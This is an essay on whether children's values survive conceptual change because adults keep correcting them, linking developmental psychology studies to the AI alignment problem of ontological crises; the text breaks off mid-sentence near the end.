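# Do children keep their values through conceptual change because adults keep correcting them?

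## The question and the proposed explanation

Children rebuild some of their most basic concepts as they grow up. A four-year-old and a twelve-year-old both use the words "animal", "alive", "dead" and "person", but developmental psychologists have good evidence that they mean different things by these words. Many of a child's values nevertheless seem to last through these years. A value here is a lasting disposition to care about something and to act on it, even when nobody is watching. A girl who cares about her brother at four usually still cares about him at twelve, though her ideas of what a person is and what makes someone family have changed.

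One possible explanation is that other people help her do this. Parents, peers, teachers and the wider culture go on correcting a child's conduct for years after the child first learns a value, and they may also restate the value in whatever terms the child has come to think in. Whether this explanation is true is a question in psychology, but it also matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Some people in that field cite the stability of human values as a reason to expect an AI system's learned values to last as its capabilities grow. If people keep their values only because others keep correcting them, the comparison instead suggests that AI systems would need continued human feedback.

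### Conceptual change in childhood

The psychologist Susan Carey has spent decades studying how children's concepts change, and one of her examples comes from her own daughter, Eliza. Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev (2015) retell it in *Theories of Development*. When Eliza was three, she said it was funny that "statues are not alive, but you can still see them." Asked what was funny about that, she explained that Grampa was dead, and that this was sad because they would never see him again. Carey tried to explain that animals and plants are alive, so they can die, whereas statues, tables and chairs were never alive, so they cannot. Eliza thought this over and agreed that it was funny, since tables and chairs are not alive either and we can still see them.

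Eliza knew that Grampa was dead and that statues are not alive. Carey's diagnosis is that Eliza did not distinguish being alive from being real, present and active, so for her "not alive" covered both the dead and the inanimate. With that single concept, it is puzzling that a statue is not alive but can still be seen.

Learning a fact doesn't change concepts like this. A child who finds out that whales breathe air gains a new belief, but it uses concepts she already had. Carey and her co-authors call a change in beliefs "belief revision", and use "conceptual change" only for changes in the concepts themselves. A preschooler doesn't yet have the concepts to understand what an adult means by "animals and plants are alive", so she can't learn it just by being told. She also has to learn the new concepts together, because they are partly defined by one another.

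They describe several ways a concept can change. It can split, as Eliza's "not alive" later splits into dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent. Two concepts can merge, as "animal" and "plant" do when the child forms the idea of a living thing. Or the core of a concept can change. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, lists such changes between roughly the ages of 4 and 12: children first think of a baby as essentially a small, helpless animal, and later as an offspring; they first think of death as a kind of motionlessness, and later as the collapse of the body's machinery; they divide "family" into biological family and social family; and they first use people as the model for everything that behaves, and later see a person as one animal among many. The older child has acquired a simple biology, in which air, food and water keep a body going and death is its breakdown.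 This biology first appears at around 6 or 7 on average.

Facts alone do not seem to produce conceptual change. Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, tested adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes severe intellectual disability but spares language and the ability to pick up information. According to a later summary by Carey and colleagues, these adults had the factual knowledge of typical 12-year-olds, but none showed the biological understanding of a typical 6-year-old. Teaching can help children make the change, however. When Virginia Slaughter and her co-workers taught children what the internal organs are for, the children's answers about death improved as much as their answers about organs, although the lessons did not focus on death.

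Psychologists dispute the details. Carey thinks preschoolers understand animals through a theory of behaviour and mind, while others think they already have an early theory of biology, which would make the later change smaller. Johnson and Carey grant that no sharp line separates conceptual change from the enrichment of existing knowledge, and that conceptual change always takes years. Because it is so slow, a child never suddenly has new concepts alongside her old values, and the people around her have a long time to correct her.

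### Ontological crises

Writers on AI have described a similar problem. They use "ontology" to mean the set of kinds of things an agent uses to model the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what happens when an agent's goal refers to things in its ontology and the agent then adopts a better ontology. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental or even clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them at all. The agent is in an ontological crisis because it still has its goal but cannot tell which states of the new model satisfy it.

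Let $O_0$ be the set of states in the old model and $O_1$ the set of states in the new one. The agent's goal is a utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$, which assigns each old state a number according to how good it is. Because $U$ is not defined on $O_1$, the agent needs a map $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$ that matches each new state to an old state or a mixture of old states. The composite $U \circ \phi$ then scores the new states, and those scores depend on where $\phi$ comes from.

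de Blanc derives it from the structure of the two models. He looks for a map $\phi$ and a companion map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$, that let each model stand in for the other as well as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will sense. A computer search then adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch small.

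He tried this on a toy case in which an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matched the ends to the ends and the new middle square to the two old inner squares, each with a weight of about one half. Under that map, the right-hand square gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

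The result depends heavily on the choice of goal, because the agent can sense the right-hand end directly in both models. If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5, and it is hard to say whether that is a faithful translation or an accident of the method. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it works only for a certain class of models and requires too much computation for large ones. Eight years later, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still listed ontological crises among the open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they model.

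A child can face an everyday version of the same difficulty. Suppose a four-year-old has learned to be gentle with living things. Preschoolers often think that the sun and the wind are alive and that plants are not, so for her the rule covers dogs and beetles but not dandelions. By eight or nine, her concept of a living thing includes dandelions. Neither the rule as she learned it nor her knowledge of biology settles whether she should now mind pulling one up.

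One could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's raw sensations or a reward signal, which stay the same whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this for AI systems because their builders care about the world, and a signal is only a proxy for it that the agent might learn to manipulate. He closes by suggesting that we find out how humans reinterpret their values when they face ontological crises of their own.

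### The argument from human stability

Some people in AI alignment discussions think the human case is encouraging. People revise their picture of the world a great deal over a lifetime but mostly go on caring about the same things, and they learn many of those values rather than being born with them. So a learning system can keep its values while its ontology changes, and an AI system that has learned good values may well do the same. Some researchers use this as part of a broader case for studying how humans acquire their values.

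A short exchange on an online forum contains both the argument and its main difficulty. It took place under *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that argues against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. The essay argues that an agent expresses its goals in an ontology and that growing intelligence changes the ontology, so the goals are likely to change too. To keep a goal such as making paperclips, the agent would constantly have to translate between its latest physics and an everyday notion of bent wire.

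One commenter was surprised to hear that keeping goals through a change of ontology is hard. He wrote that humans do it "super easily". Physics undergraduates, for example, do not usually change their tastes in art or give up sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. He allowed that people might have some special ingredient that neural networks lack. Another commenter replied that it depends on the change, since some changes of ontology make no difference to goals and others make a huge one. Coming to believe, or ceasing to believe, in an all-powerful and good creator God can certainly change what a person wants. The same case appears in the wiki entry on ontological crises on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion happens. The entry describes a believer who loses faith, finds that motives based on it no longer make sense, and has to rebuild a set of preferences to suit the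 new view of the world.

I̶t̶ The two examples differ in a way that explains the disagreement.

Learning quantum mechanics doesn't change a person's taste in painting, because that taste doesn't depend on the concept of a particle. The quantum mechanics example therefore shows that goals survive changes in concepts they never used. This is reassuring, but it doesn't address de Blanc's problem, which concerns goals that do use the changed concepts, as a believer's goal of doing God's will uses the concept of God. Childhood is a better test because many values use concepts that change during it, such as person, animal, death and family.

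People can also come through a crisis with different values. Human Iterations' *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) grants that humans weather such crises "amazingly well", but argues that they cope because their values can drift. It describes a person as a loose collection of perspectives that differ from hour to hour, take in parts of other people, and are reconciled through internal argument when the world turns out to be different. This explanation should worry an optimist, and the essay expects any AI system capable of pioneering science to be open to drift as well. Hindsight also makes human values look steadier than they were, because someone looking back is apt to call the values that lasted her real ones and dismiss the rest as phases.

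### The explanation under test

Even where a value plainly does last, the argument from human stability takes for granted that the learner is what preserves it. Children are a poor example of learners left to themselves. While a child's concept of a person is changing, other people are telling her to share, asking how her brother felt, and objecting when she is unkind. So the value may last because others keep re-teaching it. Other explanations compete with this one (the child may carry the value across unaided, for instance), and "other people matter" is in any case too vague to test. It can mean at least these claims:

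- The acquisition claim: a child needs other people for a value to form.
- The upkeep claim: a child needs other people for a value, once formed, to last.
- The translation claim: a child needs other people to restate a value when the concepts in which she learned it change.

Only the upkeep and translation claims concern whether values survive conceptual change. The acquisition claim could be entirely true without undermining the optimist's argument. A child may need a parent to hold the saddle while she learns to ride a bicycle, but need nobody once she can ride. Psychologists call this kind of help scaffolding. It lets a learner do what she cannot yet do alone, and the helper intends to withdraw it. Ongoing correction means continuing to give a child feedback on her conduct after she has first learned a value. According to the upkeep claim, the value would fade without this feedback.

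The upkeep claim could also be true without the translation claim, and vice versa. A value might need regular reminders even if the child's concepts never changed, much as a language fades without use. Or it might last for years without reminders and go wrong only when a concept it depends on changes, as a rule against lying could if the child's idea of a lie changed. The upkeep claim predicts losses whenever correction stops, while the translation claim predicts them only when help is missing during a conceptual change. In that case, the child might hold the value as strongly as before but apply it to the wrong things.

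In de Blanc's notation, the translation claim is that other people supply $\phi$. Eliza's conversation suggests that this is difficult. Her mother offered a correct restatement in adult terms, but Eliza interpreted it using the concepts she already had. This is only one anecdote, and it concerns a belief about statues, not a value. Still, an adult who wants to help a child keep a value through a conceptual change has to express it in words the child can use at the time, or restate it once the child has the new concepts.

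Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. If five-year-olds whose parents explain their rules are kinder than other five-year-olds, that may support the acquisition claim, but it provides little evidence about the other two. To test those, researchers need to start with a value the child already has and track whether the child keeps it after the correction stops, or while the concepts the value depends on are changing.

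## How other people could hold a value in place

Other people could preserve a child's values in at least three ways. They can correct what she does, explain a value again in terms she now understands, and keep using the words in which she learned it. The circumstances that put a value at risk depend on which of these it relies on.

### Correcting what a child does

The simplest way other people could hold a child's value in place is by correcting the child. An adult notices what the child does and objects or approves, and the child acts a little differently next time. Repeated for years, this could keep a habit from lapsing, and the adult wouldn't need to know how the child thinks about it.

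Correction could even carry a value through a conceptual change without anyone intending it to. The girl who learned at four to be gentle with living things didn't yet count plants as alive. If at eight she tears up a neighbour's seedlings and her father objects, she learns that the rule extends to seedlings. After enough such incidents she would apply it roughly as an adult does, even if her father never told her what plants are. But he can only object to what he sees, so the rule stays as it was for anything she does alone or never has occasion to do.

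In practice parents mix correction with other kinds of teaching. Grusec (2019), in *How Values Are Learned*, distinguishes several kinds of situation in which children acquire values. In "control", a parent responds to misbehaviour with reward or punishment and usually some reasoning, as when a 14-year-old yells at his little brother and their mother tries to get him to manage his temper. In "guided learning", a parent teaches without any misbehaviour to correct, as when an eight-year-old asks why a man is lying in a doorway and her father starts a conversation about people who are homeless. Children also learn by joining in, for instance by walking the dogs at an animal shelter with their parents. Joining in could maintain a value for years with hardly any correction.

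Psychologists say a child has internalized a value when she comes to act on it as her own, without outside pressure. How hard the adult pushes may affect whether this happens. Grusec and Davidov, in *Socializing Children*, describe a "minimal sufficiency principle", which holds that the best amount of pressure is just enough to get the behaviour. If a father threatens his daughter to make her share, she can explain her sharing by the threat. If he barely has to press her, she is more likely to conclude that sharing is right, which should keep her sharing when nobody is checking.

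Suppose a boy behaves well under a strict teacher and badly as soon as she leaves. He may have held a value that faded without her correction, or he may never have held it. This ambiguity complicates any test of whether adults' corrections keep children's values in place.

### Explaining the value again

In a 1970 review of research, the psychologist Martin Hoffman divided discipline into three types. As Grusec and Davidov summarise him, power assertion covers physical punishment, loss of privileges, force and threats. Love withdrawal uses the child's fear of losing the parent's affection. Induction means giving the child reasons, especially about how her behaviour has affected someone else. On average, children whose mothers used more power assertion showed less sign of a conscience, and children whose mothers used more induction showed more. Love withdrawal was unrelated to conscience,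 although Robert Sears and his co-workers had earlier interviewed 379 mothers and found it effective when the mother was also warm. The few studies of fathers then available did not show the same pattern.

Hoffman thought that power assertion makes a child angry and turns her attention to herself, while love withdrawal makes her anxious, which can keep her from taking in the message. In induction, the method he favoured, the parent keeps her attention on the person she has hurt, draws on her empathy, and explains how to behave and why. He later added that the parent also needs to apply moderate pressure or disapproval, so even induction includes some correction.

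When a child's concepts change, a reason can settle cases that the bare rule leaves open, such as whether the dandelion matters. If the girl's parents always said "because it hurts them", she can work out that the dandelion doesn't matter, since she has no evidence that it feels anything. If they said "because they are trying to grow", she can work out that it does matter. In de Blanc's terms, the reason helps her choose the map from the new model back to the old one. A child who has understood the reason could then apply it without an adult present.

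Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, argue that discipline leads to internalization in two steps. The child has to perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it. They list three things that make acceptance more likely: the child sees what the parent did as appropriate, she is motivated to take the parent's position, and she feels that the value came from herself.

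Conceptual change causes trouble at the first step. When Eliza's mother explained what it is to be alive, Eliza took her to mean something else and agreed with that. A child could likewise wholeheartedly accept a different value from the one her parents meant, and nobody might notice until a case arises where the two values differ.

*Beyond Cognition* (1994), a commentary published alongside the account, judged that the account fits middle childhood and adolescence best because it concentrates on how children process information. For younger children, the commentary pointed to other processes, such as looking to adults for cues about how to react and being sensitive to violations of standards. The simple biology described earlier first appears at around 6 or 7, so explanation could plausibly help with the later part of that change, but it is less likely to help with whatever happens at 3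 or 4.

If parents succeed by Grusec and Goodnow's standards, their child regards the value as her own idea, so it would be odd if she lost it because they stopped mentioning it. Successful explanation therefore supports the acquisition claim more naturally than the upkeep claim, although she could still need a new explanation after a later conceptual change.

### Words whose meaning the community fixes

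In the 1970s the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that what a person's words refer to depends partly on other people. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still meant elms, because some people in his community could tell them apart. Burge imagined a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. When his doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, the man accepts that he was mistaken, rather than insisting that he meant something else by the word. Burge concluded that the man's belief had been about arthritis all along, though he had misunderstood what arthritis is.

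The same could hold for a child and the word "alive". She learned it from adults and uses it to talk with them, so it may already refer to a category that includes dandelions, even while she denies that dandelions are alive. If her value is attached to the word, the value still applies to the same things as her theory of living things changes. The word "lie" could work the same way for a rule against lying.

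In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, Carey (2004) gives words a similar role in the process by which new concepts arise, which she calls bootstrapping. According to the summary in *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts*, the learner starts with only an empty symbol, such as a word, that holds a place for the concept. She learns how this symbol relates to other symbols, which may all be new to her too. Only later does she learn, by analogy, to recognise situations that fit the symbol, and those situations give the concept its content. A student of statistics can learn that "alpha" and "the critical value" move in opposite directions before knowing what either is. A child can likewise learn that living things grow, need food and die before she has a theory of biology that connects these facts. If she has also learned that we should be gentle with living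 things, she already has that sentence when she acquires the new concept.

A word with the right reference doesn't preserve a value by itself, because a value includes a disposition to act. *Metacognition and abstract concepts* points out that merely having the word "anger" doesn't enable anyone to recognise anger or respond to it appropriately. So a child's rule could be about plants, in Burge's sense, for years while she happily tramples them. But the right word does make the adult's job easier. The girl already accepts that she should be gentle with living things, so her father only has to convince her that plants are living things, and she has reason to see this as a correction of her own mistake.

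Shared words also require much less effort from other people than correction does. Nobody has to watch the child or object to anything, as long as people around her keep talking. But if the community starts to use "family" or "person" differently, the child's values may shift along with everyone else's, and she would have no independent way to notice.

### Help that fades and help that never ends

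This leaves open how long the help must last. The word "scaffolding" comes from a 1976 study in which David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross watched a tutor help children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. The tutor let the children do as much as they could, tried talking them through it before stepping in, and decided what to do next by whether the child had just succeeded. Pea (2004) argues in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* that such help counts as scaffolding only if it fades as the learner improves. When it never fades, he prefers the term "distributed intelligence", because the ability then belongs to people and their tools together. He observes that for many activities that involve computers, it makes no sense to ask whether the person could do them alone.

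If other people maintain a boy's kindness, he should still be kind when he is alone for an afternoon, but less so after a year without anyone who cares whether he is kind. Someone who is kind only under supervision doesn't value kindness, so we couldn't call his kindness a value that he and his family hold together.

The idea that character needs lifelong support is very old. Aristotle, in the last chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, says that a good upbringing isn't enough. Adults must go on practising what they learned as children, and so "we need laws and customs to cover the whole of life". He thinks a father's orders are too weak for this, because they lack the power to compel and because people hate those who oppose their impulses, even when those people are right. They don't resent the law in the same way. (He grants that a father has an advantage inside the household, where children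 start out with affection and a readiness to obey.)

His reason is that most people "obey necessity rather than argument", but in the same chapter he reports the view that a good person, whose mind is on what is noble, will listen to argument. He also does not distinguish between two things that might preserve a person's character, continued practice and the laws that make people practise. If practice is enough to preserve it, an adult who goes on acting kindly for her own reasons can stay kind without anyone correcting her.

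Some recent philosophers go further than Aristotle and accept that a person's good character may always depend heavily on particular relationships and settings. They were responding to situationism, the view that what people do depends far more on details of the setting than on character, which Gilbert Harman and John Doris brought into philosophy from social psychology. They draw on David Hume for an account of virtue that allows for this dependence, which is harder for an Aristotelian to accept because Aristotle expects a virtuous person's character to be firm. Situationism had lost ground in psychology before philosophers took it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, many psychologists had left the movement by the 1980s, and very few would now accept its original claims. The philosophical argument is not evidence that people's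 characters depend on their friends, although they may do so.

### How a value could last without help

A value might also survive a conceptual change because the old concept remains. Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016), in *Bundles of Contradiction*, collect evidence that people who learn a scientific concept often keep the earlier, intuitive one. Adults take longer to say that plants are alive than that animals are. In one experiment, college-educated adults judged statements from ten fields as quickly as they could. In every field, they were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed. Science professors were more accurate than students on those statements but no faster. People with Alzheimer's disease were more willing than healthy people of their age to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals can drink, which is the kind of explanation children like.

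Most of this evidence concerns classification and explanation, but one experiment comes closer to values because people had to choose how to act. Eugene Subbotsky showed adults a box that seemed to damage a stamp when someone cast a "magic spell". All of them said it was an illusion, but a third refused to put their driving licence in the box, and two thirds refused to put in their passport. If an idea people reject can still guide what they do, a concept a child has outgrown might still guide which living things she treats gently. Shtulman and Lombrozo concede that the evidence from speed and errors is indirect and that other explanations are possible. Coexistence would also preserve the value in its old form. The girl would go on sparing beetles and ignoring dandelions, which an adult might see as loyalty to the value or as a failure to extend it.

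For some values the problem may not arise, because the child cares about a particular person or thing. A girl's love for her brother doesn't depend on what she thinks a person is. When she learns that people are animals, she doesn't have to work out whether to keep loving him. This probably explains much of the stability people notice in their own values, since much of what they care most about is particular people or things. The explanation works less well for honesty or fairness, which have to apply to strangers too. Even the girl who loves her brother needs general concepts to decide what to do for him. A child who thinks of death as lying still may try to wake a dead pet, while an older child who loved it just as much would bury it.

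Another proposal, from discussions of AI alignment, is that people don't translate most of their values. They start with a few inborn needs, such as feeling loved, safe and competent, and learn to value whatever has met those needs. When their concepts change, they work out again what would meet them. American law changed in a similar way after the aeroplane was invented. A landowner traditionally owned everything above the land to an indefinite height, which had never mattered much. Congress then made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, partly because every flight would otherwise have exposed the operator to countless lawsuits. The old concept of ownership didn't settle how high a landowner's rights reached, so people went back to what they wanted ownership and travel for.

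This proposal is a rival to the translation claim, since the child does the restating. It is less clearly a rival to the upkeep claim, because feeling loved depends on how other people behave. If a boy shares his toys to get affection, and the affection stops depending on sharing, the same need will lead him to do something else. The proposal's supporters accept that people also come to value some things for their own sake after being rewarded for them, so a generous child doesn't need praise for the rest of her life. But in that case internalization keeps the value stable, and the inborn needs explain only how it began.

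### An example with invented numbers

A small model shows how correction could hide the damage done by a conceptual change. All the numbers in it are invented. Let $v$ be the strength of a value between 0 and 1, measured by how reliably the child acts on it in the cases that an adult would say it covers. Each month the value loses 5% of its strength, and ongoing correction closes 20% of the gap between its strength and 1:

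$$v_{t+1} = v_t - 0.05\,v_t + 0.2\,(1 - v_t) = 0.75\,v_t + 0.2$$

The value settles at 0.8, where it loses 0.04 a month and correction restores 0.04.

Suppose a conceptual change halves the value's strength from 0.8 to 0.4, because the child no longer connects the value with half of the cases. If correction continues, the distance to 0.8 shrinks by a quarter each month. The strength after $n$ months is then $0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.75^n$, or about 0.73 after six months and 0.79 after twelve. If correction has stopped, the strength falls by 5% each month. It is then $0.4 \times 0.95^n$, or about 0.29 after six months and 0.22 after twelve.

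A researcher who surveyed the child just before the change and again a year later would record 0.80 and 0.79 and miss the dip. She would have to visit soon after the change to catch it, such as one month later, when the strength is still only 0.50. A yearly survey would therefore show steady scores whether the value never weakened or other people restored it after it fell by half.

Real conceptual change takes years, and Shtulman and Lombrozo note that even theories in which a new concept replaces the old one allow for many intermediate steps. If the same halving is spread evenly over 24 months, each month's step removes just under 3% of the value's strength. With correction, $v$ then never falls below about 0.7, and even monthly surveys might not detect the change. Without correction, it ends at about 0.12, because the small steps and the monthly losses add up. Gradual change therefore makes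 other people's corrections easier to make and harder to detect. It makes those corrections unnecessary only if the child can make each adjustment herself, which is more plausible when the adjustments are small.

### What should happen when the support stops

With the same numbers, the upkeep claim corresponds to the monthly loss of 5%, and the translation claim corresponds to a halving that the child can't repair alone. Every case in the table starts at 0.8, and all correction stops at once. In the cases where a concept changes, it changes suddenly, at the moment correction stops.

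| What is true | Strength after 6 and 12 months if no concept changes | Strength after 6 and 12 months if a concept changes |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep claim only | 0.59, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.43 |
| Translation claim only | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Both | 0.59, 0.43 | 0.29, 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 |

The most informative cases are those in which support stops but the relevant concepts stay the same, because only the upkeep claim predicts that the child will then lose the value. The acquisition claim applies only before the value has formed, and it predicts that a child who loses support early enough will never acquire the value.

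The rival explanations mostly predict that the child keeps the value, but they differ about which values last and in what form. If the old concept survives, a child without support should keep applying the value to the old cases, perhaps most clearly when she has to answer quickly. If her values are attachments to particular people and things, she should keep her loyalties while her general rules weaken. If she derives her values from inborn needs, a value should last as long as it meets the need and disappear when her circumstances change and it no longer does, even if her concepts stay the same. If she can make small adjustments unaided, slow conceptual change should do little harm to her values, and fast change should do more.

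The kind of support that has stopped also matters. A girl who leaves home at fifteen loses her parents' correction and explanations, but she still hears people use the words "lie" and "fair". If shared words are enough to hold a value in place, she should keep her values. They would be at greater risk if she moved somewhere that people used those words differently.

Support seldom stops altogether, and judging by the model, the effect of a partial loss would be hard to see. If correction closes 10% of the gap each month instead of 20%, the value falls from 0.8 to 0.69 after a year and eventually settles at about 0.67. So children whose families correct them half as much as others do might be only slightly less kind, even if they would lose most of their kindness without correction.

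## Observation of families: how much correction children get, and what it predicts

The upkeep claim requires that adults correct children often. They do correct toddlers often, but only a small part of that correction is about how toddlers treat other people. There is less evidence about older children, and most of it concerns what adults say and how they say it, rather than how often they correct.

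### Toddlers at home

*Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) studied 26 middle-class families in a metropolitan area of the western United States. An observer visited each family when the child was about 14 months old, and most families again at 19 and 24 months. Each visit lasted two and a half hours and included a meal, with the mother and an older sibling always present. The observer filmed the child and logged every time the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or criticised the child for it.

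The mothers stepped in 1,861 times over 72 visits, about ten times an hour. Only 120 of these were about hurting someone, usually a parent or sibling and sometimes a pet. Quarrels over property were even rarer, and Dahl left them out of the count.

| | Hurting others | The child's own safety | Mess, breakage or inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all occasions | 6.4% | 37.6% | 56.0% |
| Mother first stepped in after the act | 33% | 7% | 10% |
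| Share of commands that were direct ("Don't hit your brother") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother compromised or gave way | 2.5% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Child stopped at the first objection | 59% | 42% | 46% |

The 120 occasions work out to one every hour and a half. At that rate, a toddler awake for twelve hours a day would face about eight objections a day to hurting others, or nearly three thousand a year. The real number is probably lower, because a sibling was present at every visit, which gave the child more opportunities to hurt someone.

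The amount of correction also seems to vary a lot between families. In 3 of the 22 families that had all three visits, the mother never objected to the child hurting anyone. At the average rate, she would have objected five times. If objections came at random at that rate, fewer than one family in a hundred would have had none. Perhaps some toddlers hardly ever hit, or some mothers let it pass.

Mothers were firmest about hurting others, even though coders rated the possible injury as more serious, on average, in the safety incidents. Dahl offers two other explanations. A mother can put a gate across the stairs, but she can't do much to stop a toddler from hitting a brother who is sitting next to him. A toddler also learns from falling off the sofa, but hitting someone doesn't hurt him, so he depends on other people's reactions to learn that it is wrong. This is a good argument for the acquisition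 claim, at least for hurting others.

The mothers gave a reason on 41% of all occasions. When they explained why the child shouldn't hurt someone, they most often mentioned the other person's pain or harm (63% of the occasions with an explanation). A reason like this could later help the girl with the dandelion.

But these children were very young. Children judge by age three that it is wrong to hurt others, so Dahl was observing the period when that value forms. The claim that correction maintains children's values is about later years. We can't assume the figures hold for those years, because children hurt others less often as they grow out of toddlerhood, and their parents presumably have less to correct.

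This decline doesn't count against the upkeep claim, although children become gentler as they get less correction. Adults correct children when they lapse, so a child who seldom lapses receives little correction, even if she would eventually lose the value without it.

### What older children hear

In *Moral Socialization in Mother-Child Conversations about Hurting Siblings and Friends*, Scirocco (2014) asked 34 mothers to talk with their seven-year-olds about a time the child had hurt a friend and a time the child had hurt a younger sibling. When the victim was a friend, mothers talked more about making amends and how the incident might affect the friendship. When it was a sibling, they more often condemned the act and encouraged the child to explore feelings of guilt. Scirocco suggests this may be because hurting a friend can end the friendship, but hurting a sibling doesn't end the family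 tie.

Scirocco also describes research by Holly Recchia and Cecilia Wainryb on how parents discuss harm with their children. Some parents ask what the child was trying to do, or how she could tell that the other person was upset. One parent told a child to remember that "everybody handles grief differently". These conversations go well beyond telling a toddler that biting hurts, because they teach the child that she can hurt someone by misunderstanding them and that the same remark may hurt one person but not another.

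We should expect conversations like these, in which an adult restates "don't hurt people" as the child's idea of a person grows richer, whether or not the translation claim is true. Parents pitch what they say at the level the child has already reached, so a parent may be following the child's new understanding rather than supplying it. To tell which, a researcher would have to measure children's concepts before and after such talks, and compare them with the concepts of children whose parents don't talk to them this way.

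Parents don't always use these conversations to correct the child, either. *It's OK to Be Mad, Even When You're Wrong*, a student project by Robinson with Recchia and Wainryb, found that 77% of mothers' explanations for their child's harmful behaviour also justified it. A mother may say that the child was tired, or that the other boy started it. Robinson thinks that explanations tied to the event let parents avoid concluding that the child has a bad character. That could help the child keep thinking of herself as kind, which might do more to help her keep the value than another scolding would. Such explanations are still very different from the steady objection that the simplest version of the upkeep claim assumes.

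Researchers arranged all of these conversations, so we can't tell from them how often a seven-year-old has one at home. The content also varies between mothers. In *Maternal Communication with Preschool Children about Morality*, a study in southern Brazil, mothers shared a picture book with their preschoolers. Their most common judgement was that it was wrong for one child in the book to push or hit another, but they differed considerably in which acts they called wrong and whether they explained why.

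### Correction by other children

Children also correct each other. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* reviews research finding that, from around age three, children protest without prompting when someone breaks the rules of a simple game or harms somebody else, even if they aren't affected themselves. According to *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations*, Ingram and Bering found that children told adults about harm more than about broken classroom rules, and suggested that children may mainly tattle about things that upset them.

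A child whose parents rarely correct her may therefore still get plenty of correction at nursery, which complicates any comparison between strict and lax parents. A child who holds a value also helps to maintain it in others, and she hears herself state the rule each time she objects.

Children of the same age are less likely to help each other carry a value over to a new concept. A six-year-old who thinks that plants aren't alive won't object when her friend tramples some seedlings. Peers could thus keep a value from fading, but it would stay attached to the old concept, and an older child or an adult would have to extend it.

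Piaget thought that peers mattered more than parents for moral development. Grusec and Davidov explain that, in his view, a parent's authority leaves children little opportunity to learn why different points of view matter. Children seem to argue about different things with each other than with their parents. Scirocco cites work by Judy Dunn and Penny Munn in which siblings fought over rights and possessions, while mothers and children fought over daily routines and damage to property. This fits Dahl's observations, in which most of mothers' objections were about mess and inconvenience.

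The anthropologist David Lancy has argued that adults rarely teach children deliberately in most of the societies ethnographers have described, and that children there learn mainly by watching and joining in. If he is right, children can keep their values without the patient explanations that Hoffman recommended to parents. But people who rarely teach children may still correct them often. In many societies older children do much of the child-rearing, and an older sister who minds a toddler all day can object to biting as firmly as any mother in Dahl's study.

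### What children do when left alone

To find out whether a child follows a rule as her own, researchers can leave her alone with a temptation. Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has done this in several long-running studies. In her earlier work, toddlers and preschoolers who kept their parents' rules better when alone went on to behave better, according to their parents and teachers. For the mothers' rules, the child's view of herself explained part of this link. Children who kept those rules when alone were more likely to describe themselves as good in an interview with puppets.

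Herbert, Kim and Kochanska (2025), in *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, report one such test with children aged four and a half. At the start of a laboratory visit the parent told the child not to touch the attractive objects on a low shelf. Near the end, the parent repeated the rule, asked the child to sort some blocks in front of the shelf, and left for eight minutes. Coders checked each five seconds of film for touches. In another test, an experimenter asked the child to guess which toy animals were hidden under scarves, touching them with only one fingertip and not peeking, and then went away for three minutes. The child couldn't win without cheating. (The experimenter afterwards apologised for using the wrong animals, and the child played an easier round until she won a prize.)

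The children mostly left the shelf alone. On average, coders recorded about eight touches per hundred intervals after the mother's prohibition and five after the father's. Children who disobeyed one parent also tended to disobey the other, with a correlation of 0.50, and children who touched the objects tended to break the rules of the guessing game. By this age, a child's conduct when alone is fairly consistent across parents and rules. Some of that consistency may come from self-control, which isn't a value but helps a child act on her values.

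These results are evidence against the idea that preschoolers behave well only while someone is watching. They are much weaker evidence about the upkeep claim, which predicts a loss over months or years. The parent had repeated the rule just before leaving, and the child was alone for only eight minutes.

Herbert and colleagues also followed an older group of 102 families for longer. They observed how forcefully each parent controlled the child at four and a half, asked the child at eight how much she could trust and rely on each parent, and measured several outcomes at ten and twelve. One outcome was how far the child embraced adult values, measured by a questionnaire with items such as whether a kid who smokes is cool. Parents also rated how helpful and considerate the child was.

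The children's answers at ten and twelve correlated at 0.39, and their mothers' ratings at 0.75. The first figure looks low for something that is supposed to last, but the questionnaire was not very reliable (0.69 and 0.64 at the two ages), and unreliable answers correlate less than the values behind them. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

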